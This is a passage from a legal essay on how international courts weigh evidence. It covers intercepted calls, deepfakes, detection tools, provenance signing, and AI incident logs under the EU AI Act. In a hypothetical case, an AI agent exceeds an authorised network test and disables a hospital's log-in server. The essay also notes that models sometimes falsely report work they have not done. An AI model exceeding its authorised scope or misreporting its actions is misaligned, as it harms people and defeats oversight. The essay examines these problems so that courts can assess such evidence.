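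The ECtHR's criteria for reports are much like the ICJ's. In Saadi v. Italy (2008), it considered the source's independence, reliability and objectivity, the author's reputation, the seriousness of the investigation, and whether other sources agreed. The same year, in NA. v. the United Kingdom, it added the author's presence in the country and ability to report from there. But in Sufi and Elmi v. the United Kingdom (2011), it accepted that investigators cannot always get near a conflict and may have to rely on people with first-hand knowledge. This is a more balanced version of Myanmar's access test, because the court treats absence from the country as a reason to look for better sources.

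Intercepted phone calls were important in the MH17 part of the case. Ukraine's security service had recorded separatists discussing an anti-aircraft missile system, and an international team of investigators had compared calls with phone-company data, photographs and videos of the launcher on the road. Russia had publicly dismissed much of this as fabricated. A Dutch court examined the material and convicted three men in their absence in November 2022.

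The Strasbourg judges could build on that work without deciding anyone's guilt. They found that either a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, but did not need to decide which because Russia was responsible for both. The Dutch judges had needed to establish what each defendant had done, and they acquitted a fourth man even though they were sure where the missile had come from.

Intercepted calls between separatist leaders and Russian officials also helped to prove that Russia controlled the separatists, since they could show who asked for weapons and who gave instructions. If genuine, such calls are strong evidence of a relationship because the speakers did not expect an outsider to listen. But a security service at war with one of the speakers chose which recordings to release, so judges should give most weight to calls that phone records or later events confirm.

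Russia's absence makes the judgment weaker authority on how to test digital evidence. As with Al Mahdi's guilty plea, nobody was in court to point out a wrong location or a selective recording. The earlier Dutch trial partly made up for this, because one defendant's lawyers contested the evidence there, but no such trial had covered most of the other violations in the case.

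## What changes when images and recordings can be generated by AI?

When Russia dismissed the MH17 videos and intercepted calls as fabrications, faking them convincingly would have taken skilled people a lot of work. Now anyone can generate a realistic clip within minutes by typing a description into an app.

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Judges may accept fake material as real, or dismiss real material because it could be fake. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. Judges who distrust every anonymous video will rarely be fooled, but they will lose much of the evidence from war zones that investigators can't enter.

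### Has anyone fooled an international court?

As of early December 2026, no international court appears to have found that AI generated an exhibit. The law firm website International Arbitration Attorney likewise identifies no publicly reported arbitration with a proven deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person or event. It cites EDF v. Romania (2009), in which arbitrators refused to admit an audio tape because of unresolved doubts about its authenticity, long before today's AI generators existed.

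This is only mildly reassuring, because most ICC judgments so far concern events before 2015, when nobody could have generated such footage. Under the submission approach, judges could also ignore a suspicious file without calling it fake, and nobody would know about a fake that had deceived the court.

In one US case, someone was indicted in a federal court in Texas based on fabricated audiovisual material that a confidential informant had given the government. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught the fabrication. It came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but a forger using AI could exploit the same weakness.

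The US Federal Judicial Center released a survey of federal judges in March 2026. Only 15 of the 931 judges who replied had ever faced a claim that audio or video evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). An account of the survey reposted on the website MEXC gives the response rate as 45%. The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody suspected.

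Courts do catch some fakes. In 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a case and penalised the plaintiffs for submitting a deepfake of a witness's testimony (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Such cases are rare, possibly because American lawyers can lose their licences for knowingly offering false evidence (Starling Lab, 2026). This threat protects the ICC less, because its prosecutors receive files from strangers through OTPLink and could offer a fake unknowingly.

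Some synthetic exhibits start as real recordings. In the Puloka case in Washington State, the defence offered a phone video it had sharpened with AI software, and the judge excluded the sharpened version as unreliable, according to Thomson Reuters.

### When the accused says "deepfake"

Parties in national courts have already tried to use the liar's dividend. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, lists several attempts and counts them all as failures. One was in the trial of Guy Reffitt over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Another was in a lawsuit against Tesla, where the company suggested that an interview with Elon Musk might have been a deepfake.

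In their third example, Raffaella Spone, an American mother, was publicly and falsely accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates. The claim that real videos were fake caused harm before a court could test it.

As of 2025, Jenkins and her co-authors on the TRUE project at Swansea University had seen no such defence in an atrocity case. The defence in Yekatom and Ngaïssona came close when it asked the judges to presume that all messages were misinformation, but they refused.

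Judges have generally wanted a specific reason to doubt a file's authenticity. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes State v. Amyda, in which a woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

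The Canadian Judicial Council gives similar guidance. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, judges should neither accept a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology to fake it exists, nor dismiss the claim without considering it. They should decide based on the rest of the evidence.

*New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) describes how the European Court of Human Rights handled a claim that a photograph was fake. In its 2022 decision on whether it could hear Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, the court considered a photograph that existed in two versions. There was a convincing explanation for the two versions, and Russia otherwise pointed only to signs of "potential" fakery. The judges said these fell well short of showing that the photograph had been fabricated.

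The other ruling is in a footnote to the Al Hassan judgment. The defence disputed the authenticity and integrity of several prosecution videos, but the judges found them reliable. A witness had identified some of the locations, and a geolocation expert had identified the same ones. Another expert had examined the dates in the metadata, and similar scenes appeared in videos that had been authenticated.

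All of these courts had independent support for the disputed file. The clinic video might have less, and AI weakens some of that support. A forger could give a generator photographs of the real clinic, so matching landmarks are now weaker evidence that the video is real. Satellite images would still confirm the fire, but not the men in uniform, which is the part a forger would want to invent.

The mock hearing over the Yemen airstrike video helps show which kinds of supporting evidence still work when video can be generated by AI. The fictional pilot called the video sophisticated propaganda. According to *Putting Principles into Practice*, by Minogue, Allen and colleagues, Judge Joanna Korner, who now sits at the ICC, relied on six things to establish that it was authentic and reliable.

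| What supported the video | How well it holds up against AI |
|---|---|
| A doctor's evidence about the casualties | Unaffected |
| The pilot's admission that he took part in an attack that day | Unaffected |
| The expert's analysis of place and time | Weaker, since a generator can copy a real street |
| Other posts about the attack | Weaker, since one person can generate several clips |
| The damage visible in the video | Much weaker |
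| An upload too soon after the attack for sophisticated editing | Much weaker |

The last column is an inference. If it is right, witnesses will matter even more than they did in Al Hassan, and extra clips will matter less.

### How detection tools work and fail

A detection tool is usually an AI model itself. Its developers train it on thousands of files labelled as real or fake until it picks up statistical differences between them. These may be traces a generator leaves in the fine grain of a picture, an edge where software has placed one face over another, or lips that don't quite match the sound. The tool gives each new file a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to call a file fake.

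Platforms destroy much of that fine detail. Telegram's compression, for example, can erase a generator's traces from a fake and add odd patterns to a real video. Detection tools also perform poorly on generators, faces and scenes unlike those in their training data. Many check only for altered faces, so they may have nothing to test in a generated clip of distant men beside a burning clinic.

In March 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test that uses material people shared online in 2024. It includes about 45 hours of video, 56 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured each detection tool's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

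The AUC of leading open-source deepfake detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect AUC performs no better than chance. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reported in 2025 that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. One detector trained on celebrities' faces did much worse on other people, which suggests that such tools may be unreliable for checking a militiaman's face.

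Generators and detectors have both improved since then, so these figures are not the error rates of today's tools. Still, they are a good reason to ignore a vendor's accuracy figure unless the vendor measured it on files like the one in dispute. Quick accepts that detectors are unreliable and recommends that experts document which tool they used and how, without treating any tool as decisive.

#### What a positive result means

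Even a fairly good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a prosecutor has 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, and a tool catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real videos. The tool would flag 90 fake videos and 990 real ones.

| | Fake | Real | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

A flagged video is about 92% likely to be real. If compression raises the false alarm rate to 30%, the tool flags 2,970 real videos, and a flagged video is then about 97% likely to be real.

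The calculation is the same as for the voice expert in Al Hassan. The tool's likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the judges multiply their starting odds by nine. If they already had good reason to think a particular video was as likely fake as real, a positive result would raise the probability to 90%.

A detector is therefore much more useful for checking a video that somebody has a specific reason to doubt than for screening a whole collection. A second tool helps only if it makes different mistakes, and tools trained on similar data often make the same ones. A careful forger could also test a clip on the public tools and release only a version that passes.

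### Signed capture and time stamps

Provenance methods take the opposite approach and record where a file came from when someone creates it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A phone that supports it works roughly like this:

1. The phone computes a hash value for the picture.
2. It puts the hash in a small record with details such as the time and the type of device.
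3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the phone.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which a certificate links to the manufacturer.

Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. C2PA calls the resulting history Content Credentials.

A valid signature proves that something holding the key signed this exact file and its record, and that neither has changed since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a phone that signs its recordings will also sign a recording of a screen playing an AI-generated clip. The signing system can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image from another source.

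A missing signature proves almost nothing about wartime footage. The coalition was founded in 2021, after the events in Timbuktu, Rakhine and Yemen, and most phones still don't sign their pictures. Platforms often strip the record when someone uploads a file. McDermott and her co-authors point out that many people in conflict zones probably can't afford phones with this technology. They expect most important evidence to come from ordinary phone cameras for many years.

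If 1% of genuine war videos carried valid credentials and no fakes did, a video's lack of credentials would multiply the odds that it is fake by only 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. A court that treated videos without credentials as suspicious would mainly penalise people with cheap phones.

Trusted time stamps are cheaper and work with any file. The clinic analyst would send the hash of her video to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs both. She could then prove that the file existed by that time, though not when it was filmed.

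An early time stamp is very good evidence that a recording wasn't generated by AI, because nobody can use a tool that doesn't exist yet. One ICC judge told the Swansea researchers that the phone videos from Timbuktu "can't be deepfakes" for much the same reason. But someone must be able to show that the file is old. If a video supposedly from 2012 first surfaced in 2026, a forger could have generated it that week and given it a false date. Groups that hold old footage should therefore time-stamp it now, even if no trial is expected.

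### How well do people judge footage?

Most people are poor at spotting fakes. PsyPost describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that at least one video in a series had been altered, and most still could not identify the deepfake. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a forthcoming article on what this means for American law. The article points out that the federal rules leave authenticity to human judgement, on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough, or at least know when they can't.

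In a report published by the University of Colorado Boulder, 20 experts call for special training for judges and jurors, but training may not help as much as they hope. In a TRUE experiment, Jenkins and her colleagues gave participants feedback on how well they had distinguished real videos from deepfakes. The feedback didn't improve their accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. In one version of the experiment, participants became slightly less confident, but the feedback also made them more inclined to think later videos were fake. Judges who reacted the same way would become more vulnerable to the liar's dividend without getting better at catching fakes.

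TRUE also ran a mock trial in September 2023. It filmed a criminal trial built around the Yemen video, showed the film to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert who had verified it. They worried less about deepfakes than about the absence of the person who had filmed the video and whether the evidence was strong enough to convict.

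This is encouraging about jurors' common sense, but the video was real, so it does not show that they could have spotted a fake. Jurors who believe an expert about a real video may also believe an expert who mistakes a fake for a real one.

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025, 11 of whom were sitting at the time. Nine had heard the word "deepfake" before. Two of the other three first learned about deepfakes from the interview paperwork.

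The judges expected to see fakes, and one called the Court "the prime target". But they did not think the liar's dividend, where people dismiss real evidence as fake, would be much of a problem. One judge said, "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt," and would want a reasonable basis for any claim of tampering.

Twelve judges is a large share of a court with 18, but the interviews show what judges say they would do, not how they assess a disputed video. The interviewers also told one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a convincing deepfake of the kind of video that appears in atrocity trials. That may have influenced the judge's later answers, and the claim is much less true now than when the interviews ended.

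### What should the rules require?

Most of the judges would keep the current rules, and only one of the 12 proposed new rules on admissibility. Judges already deal with forged documents and lying witnesses, and free assessment of evidence lets them adopt better techniques without asking states to amend the rules.

But the judges disagreed about who has to prove what. One thought that the party relying on a video must show that it is real and support it with testimony in court. Another thought it inefficient to demand proof for videos that nobody disputes. The two views are compatible until someone claims that a video is a deepfake without giving a reason.

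#### A threshold for alleging a fake

In the United States, a working draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(c) would require a party that alleges AI fabrication to first present enough evidence to support such a finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than usual, since American judges normally admit an exhibit if a reasonable jury could find it genuine.

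The threshold would stop lawyers from challenging every video merely because deepfakes exist. It would also disadvantage an innocent person with no forensic evidence. The defendant in the Texas case could have known that the recorded events never happened and still had only a denial to offer. At the ICC, an accused person has the right to stay silent, and a demanding threshold could weaken that right.

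Trial Chamber III's procedure in the Duterte case is a looser version of the same idea. The defence must identify a problem with a specific item, but the judges did not set how much evidence it must offer. This seems better, provided that judges accept modest reasons, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a credible alibi.

The draft rule was still under consideration in October 2026, when OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make authentication harder for American courts. In August 2025, the judiciary published a companion proposal, Rule 707, for comment. It would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, presumably including a printout of a deepfake detector's score.

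Neither proposal is in force. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that work on AI rules had stalled over worries about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI, and that officials were moving towards shelving the project. It is easier for them to wait because so few challenges have been reported.

#### Expert screening

In the Duterte case, the defence's request for expert reports was a form of screening. The prosecution wanted to exempt reputable publishers, but that exemption is too broad if it also covers the pictures they use. A judge in the Swansea study recalled a television channel showing footage from Syria as if it came from Ukraine.

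Cost is the main objection to screening everything. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article for American court managers, a forensic expert can cost several thousand dollars per project. At $3,000 per video, checking 1,000 videos would cost $3 million, not counting any experts the defence hired. Widiyani and Kian's *Standar Autentikasi Ekstrateritorial dan Chain of Custody* (2026) proposes that the ICC build its own forensic capacity and deepfake-detection procedures, which might cost less per file. Screening by software alone would be cheap, but it would produce the false alarms described above.

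#### Experts who work for the court

ICC judges have the power to order expert reports and could use it more often. One judge in the Swansea interviews said that the Court would have to become a "high-tech criminal court", with proper databases and experts to run them, and suggested learning from the UN mechanism for Syria. A court expert would help the defence most, because the defence rarely has money for its own expert. But judges might defer to an expert they had chosen, so both sides should be able to question the expert and see the expert's working files.

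It would make most sense for such an expert to examine the few videos that could decide a conviction, that the defence has a specific reason to doubt, and that no independent evidence supports. In the clinic case, satellite images could confirm that the building burned, so she could focus on the few seconds of video that show the men's faces and badges.

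## Could an AI incident record prove a case in an international court?

An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can shut down a hospital's network without anyone going near the building, so there would be no men in uniform to film. The evidence would mostly be files that companies had made and kept, which would make the trial more like the Hariri case than a dispute over the clinic video.

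As of early December 2026, no international court appears to have decided a case that depended on an AI incident record. Arbitrators could have done so without outsiders knowing, since many awards are confidential. Any account of how judges would treat these records is therefore inferred from how they have treated phone data, emails and UN reports.

### How such a case could arise

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital network in state B at 02:14 one night in March and switches off the server that lets staff log in. Doctors lose access to patients' records, ambulances go elsewhere, and one patient dies on the way to another city. The network is running again after three days.

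The agent ran on a rented server in state A, where a security consultancy controlled it. Its commands came from an AI model that another company developed and hosted. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer is the provider and the consultancy is the deployer. The provider's monitoring software had flagged the consultancy's account five days earlier, but nobody had read the alert. The consultancy says that either the agent strayed from an authorised test of a client's network or someone stole the consultancy's password.

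State B could sue state A at the ICJ if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, for example through a treaty that covers the dispute. State B might argue that the consultancy worked for state A's military, or that state A knew about the attack and let it happen. After trying the national courts, the patient's family could complain to the ECtHR that state B had failed to protect people in its hospitals. The ICC could try the consultancy's director only if the attack amounted to one of the Court's four crimes. A deliberate attack on a hospital during an armed conflict could be a war crime, but national courts would probably handle the same attack in peacetime. A client of the consultancy or the provider might have a contract that sends disputes to arbitration.

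The provider would be a party only in an arbitration. In the other cases it would just hold evidence, as the phone companies did in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, though it would still care who was blamed.

### What the records contain

| Record | Who makes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Provider, sometimes also the deployer | What the user typed and what the model answered |
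| Agent action log | Whoever runs the agent's software | Each command, with its time and result |
| Monitoring alert | Provider | An automatic flag that an account may be misusing the model |
| Report to a regulator | Provider, deployer or victim | Somebody's account of the harm and its likely cause |
| Public incident database | An outside organisation | Short summaries, often drawn from news reports |

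Some entries in an agent's log are much more reliable than others. When the agent runs a command, ordinary software records the command, the time and the computer's reply, much as a phone company logs a call. The model also writes remarks, such as "I have stopped the scan", which can be false because models sometimes report work they have not done. Judges could reasonably trust the software's entries and treat the model's remarks as cautiously as they would an anonymous caption. The same caution applies to a model's explanation of why it attacked the hospital, because that explanation is also generated text and may leave out whatever actually led to the command.

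Public databases are the weakest of these records, because ten entries about the hospital might all come from one press conference. One of the best known is the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, with which the EU wants to align its own reporting, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A database could still help prove that a danger was public knowledge, for instance if it had listed three similar attacks before March and the provider claimed that nobody could have foreseen a fourth.

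Some of these records might never exist. If the consultancy had downloaded a model with publicly available weights and run it on its own machines, no provider would have logs.

### Who has to keep logs and report incidents

The law in Europe and the United States is recent and partly not yet in force.

| Duty | Deadline or minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12: high-risk systems must be able to log events | Lifetime of the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
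| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: providers and deployers keep the logs | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers report serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53: developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
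| New York's RAISE Act: similar reports | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Paris Call: signatories share alerts about serious incidents | None | Signed November 2026, voluntary |

#### Logs

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, meaning those in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) or with listed uses such as hiring and policing (Annex III). The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that make it possible to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The article lists no specific contents for other high-risk systems, so their providers could comply without storing every prompt.

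Providers and deployers each only have to keep the logs they control, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Data protection law can also shorten the six-month retention period.

Six months is very short for an international case. The hospital's logs could lawfully be deleted in September. In The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence about 29 months after the violence began. On the same timetable, an order to preserve the hospital's logs would come almost two years too late. State B would have to write to the provider within days, and ask state A's authorities to secure the logs.

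In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation available on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, postponed the logging rules. They now start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which can now order a company it supervises to retain all data needed to check compliance with the Act. Such an order would be the fastest way to stop a deletion, but the AI Office supervises only some systems, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying model. It may use what it collects under its investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act, so state B could not assume that the files would reach The Hague.

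#### Reports

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

The reporting deadline depends partly on the word "irreversible". In its draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Only such a disruption or a widespread infringement triggers the two-day deadline. If a network outage involved a death but the network was restored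 after three days, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and that it had ten days to report because of the death.

Article 73 may not apply to the hospital case. It took effect in August 2026, as scheduled in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the provisions that define them, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. Even after that, an agent sold for testing networks would probably not count as high-risk. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would also limit Article 73 reporting to fundamental-rights violations for companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

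The provider would more likely have to report under Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". If state B were in the EU, the hospital would also have to warn its cybersecurity authority within 24 hours under the NIS2 directive.

California's definition is narrow too. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which in a cyberattack means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. One death would therefore count if the agent had escaped its developer's control, but probably not if a thief had given it orders. Whether anyone had to file a report could therefore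 depend on which of the consultancy's two explanations is correct.

#### The Paris Call

The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries signed, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. The call is not binding, and the Dutch government's website lists it as a diplomatic statement (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). President Macron said that participants in the Paris talks had backed faster alerts, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

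An alert could matter in court even though the provider had no legal duty to send it. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible partly because it must have known about the mines in its waters and did not warn ships, but the judges had to infer that knowledge. If the provider had alerted state A's government to the flagged account on 9 March, before the attack on 14 March, state B would have dated proof of what state A knew.

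### Testing four records of the attack

State B would want logs from the provider and the consultancy, the provider's report to its regulator, and the hospital's network capture, which is a copy of the traffic that passed through the hospital's internet connection.

| Test | Provider's logs | Consultancy's logs | Report to regulator | Hospital's capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Provider can confirm them | Depends on who copied the server | Regulator can confirm receipt | Technician can testify |
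| Integrity | Provider could edit them | Consultancy could edit or delete them | Good from the day of filing | Good if someone hashed it early |
| Reliability | Good for times and commands | Good, if complete | An early opinion | Good, apart from the clock |
| Corroboration | The capture | Provider's logs | None, if it repeats the provider's logs | Provider's logs |
| Attribution | To an account | To a log-in and a device | No better than its sources | To a server's address |

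#### Matching the logs with the capture

The strongest evidence would come from comparing the provider's logs with the capture, because the two companies kept their records independently. If the capture were encrypted, it would show when data arrived and from where, but not the commands. An expert could still compare the times with those in the logs.

| Command | Provider's log | Hospital's capture | Difference |
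|---|---|---|---|
| List user accounts | 02:14:07.3 | 02:14:48.5 | 41.2 s |
| Copy passwords | 02:14:19.8 | 02:15:01.1 | 41.3 s |
| Switch off log-in server | 02:14:52.6 | 02:15:33.8 | 41.2 s |
| Delete backup list | 02:15:03.1 | 02:15:44.4 | 41.3 s |

The steady difference suggests that the hospital's clock was 41 seconds fast. Both records show the same gaps between commands (12.5, 32.8 and 10.5 seconds). The gaps vary because a model takes longer to write some commands than others.

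Suppose each gap between commands in an unrelated session is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 40-second range. The chance that one gap matches to within a tenth of a second either way is 0.2 / 40, or 1 in 200. For three independent gaps, it is 1 in 200³, or 1 in 8 million. If the provider handled 8 million sessions that night, the expert should expect about one coincidental match, so four commands are not enough to rule out coincidence. With eleven commands, and therefore ten gaps, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation. The calculation fails if the agent ran a script with a fixed pause after each step, because every user of that script would produce the same gaps.

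A provider that had already seen the capture could write a log to fit it. Judges could prevent this by having each side submit a hash value of its file before either saw the other's.

The hospital might remove earlier traffic showing how the agent got in, for example to hide that it had ignored a security update. It has much less reason to invent the times of the commands, and a capture made by an outside security firm would further reduce the concern about tampering.

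#### The consultancy's files

The consultancy's logs are the easiest records to destroy and the most useful for testing its excuses. If the agent strayed, its instructions should name the client's network, and the log should record when it first contacted an address outside that network. If a thief had the password, the log should contain a log-in from an unfamiliar device, perhaps followed by new instructions. The consultancy could forge either set of entries on its own server, but it could not easily forge the same instructions in the provider's stored prompts.

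If the consultancy had wiped the server, the ICJ could let state B rely more on circumstantial evidence if state A controlled the missing files, but ICC judges could not hold the director's silence against him.

#### The report to the regulator

Reporting an incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to the Commission guidance that act legal describes. The report is also weak evidence of the cause because the provider writes it within days, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and needs only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. If state A's regulator repeats the report in its own document, the court still has only one source.

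An official finding would carry more weight if the regulator had inspected the systems itself. The AI Office's staff can enter premises, copy records and seal rooms, which brings their work closer to that of the UN investigators whom the ICJ trusted in the Myanmar case.

Statements in a report that go against the provider's own interest deserve weight, for example if it wrote that its software had flagged the account on 9 March and that nobody had read the alert. In 2005, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda, the ICJ said it would pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representative acknowledged unfavourable facts. The court was referring to states, but its reasoning applies at least as well to companies.

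#### From a server to a state

Each step from the attack to state A needs separate proof.

| Step | Best evidence | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to server | Address in the capture | The server only passed on someone else's traffic |
| Server to AI account | Matching times | Too few commands, or a common script |
| Account to person | Log-in device, payment, messages | Stolen password or shared account |
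| Person to state A | Orders, salary, contracts | He acted for a private client |

The last and hardest step is attributing the act to a state, and AI records hardly help with it. For private groups, the ICJ has required proof that the state instructed the group or had effective control over the operation. A record showing that an agent ran on a server in state A proves neither, because someone in another country could have rented the server.

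Prompts may be unusually good evidence of intent, however. Commanders rarely write down unlawful orders, but a person who uses an agent has to tell it what to do. An instruction to disable the hospital before dawn would be strong evidence against whoever typed it. An instruction to test a named client's network would support the consultancy's excuse, and the prosecutor would then need evidence that the director knew such agents might go beyond their instructions. Tests on the model after the attack might provide some of that evidence.

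### Do a provider's logs deserve the presumption?

An AI provider's usage logs resemble the phone records that ICC judges have presumed reliable. Software writes the logs automatically, many customers pay by the amount of text logged, and providers need accurate logs to investigate misuse and fix faults.

But billing gives customers a reason to check only part of the log. A customer would notice an inflated charge, but not a missing monitoring alert, an incorrect model version or an altered sentence in an old prompt. Two phone networks also each keep a record of a call between them, whereas an AI provider may hold the only complete copy of a conversation with its model.

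An AI provider also has a stake in the outcome, which the phone companies in the Hariri trial did not. It might face damages, a ban or a fall in its share price. It can edit its own database and decides which fields to store. Its staff may also write records differently once they expect a lawsuit. In the Congo case, the ICJ said it would be cautious about material specially prepared for the case or coming from a single source, and would prefer contemporaneous evidence from people with direct knowledge.

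That preference suggests drawing the line at the moment someone at the provider first learned of the attack. Suppose the hospital telephoned at 09:30. Entries that the software wrote before then are routine records and deserve the presumption, as long as the provider is not a party. Anything written or selected afterwards, including a table of "relevant" log entries, needs a witness who can explain who made it and how.

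If the provider is a party, the presumption should not apply to logs that only the provider could check. Otherwise its opponent would have to find specific irregularities in a database it cannot search. The provider could regain the presumption with little effort by sending a hash of each day's logs to an outside time-stamping service, which would not expose any customer's data. But the hash would not show whether the software had failed to record something.

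A reasonable objection to this strictness is that it rewards careless providers. Detailed logs and prompt incident reports give a provider's opponents evidence, so if courts also treat those records with suspicion, a provider that keeps almost nothing is better off. Courts can reduce the problem by treating the absence of ordinary logs as a reason to doubt the provider's own account, at least where the law required it to keep them.

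### A real accusation that depends on company records

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distill theirs to build competing models. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. This is the best available example of a state making an international accusation that only AI companies' records could fully prove.

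#### What the agencies published

The advisory describes billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) taken in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. It lists the American models that each company allegedly used and roughly when. For example, Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. The companies allegedly hid by using resellers that remove user information and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* also describes the misuse of subscriptions.

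The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no account names, internet addresses or log extracts, and do not identify the records behind them. The American companies gave more specific figures. According to Lawfare, in February 2026 Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without distilling anything. Volume alone therefore does not identify anyone, and the case depends on the evidence linking the accounts to one another and to a company.

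Just Security notes that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. It also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, on "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither the remark nor the advisory lets an outsider examine that evidence.

#### A problem with the dates

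The DeepSeek entry contains an error that a defence lawyer would find quickly. According to the entry, the company distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The models listed include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The advisory itself gives early 2025 as R1's release date.

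The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and been careless about the end date. The error does not show that the accusation is false. But impossible dates helped defeat the child-soldier charge against Yekatom, and a court would want to know whether this error came from a hurried summary or from the underlying data. The original logs would quickly show which.

#### What a court would still need

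| Claim | What the agencies offer | What a court would need |
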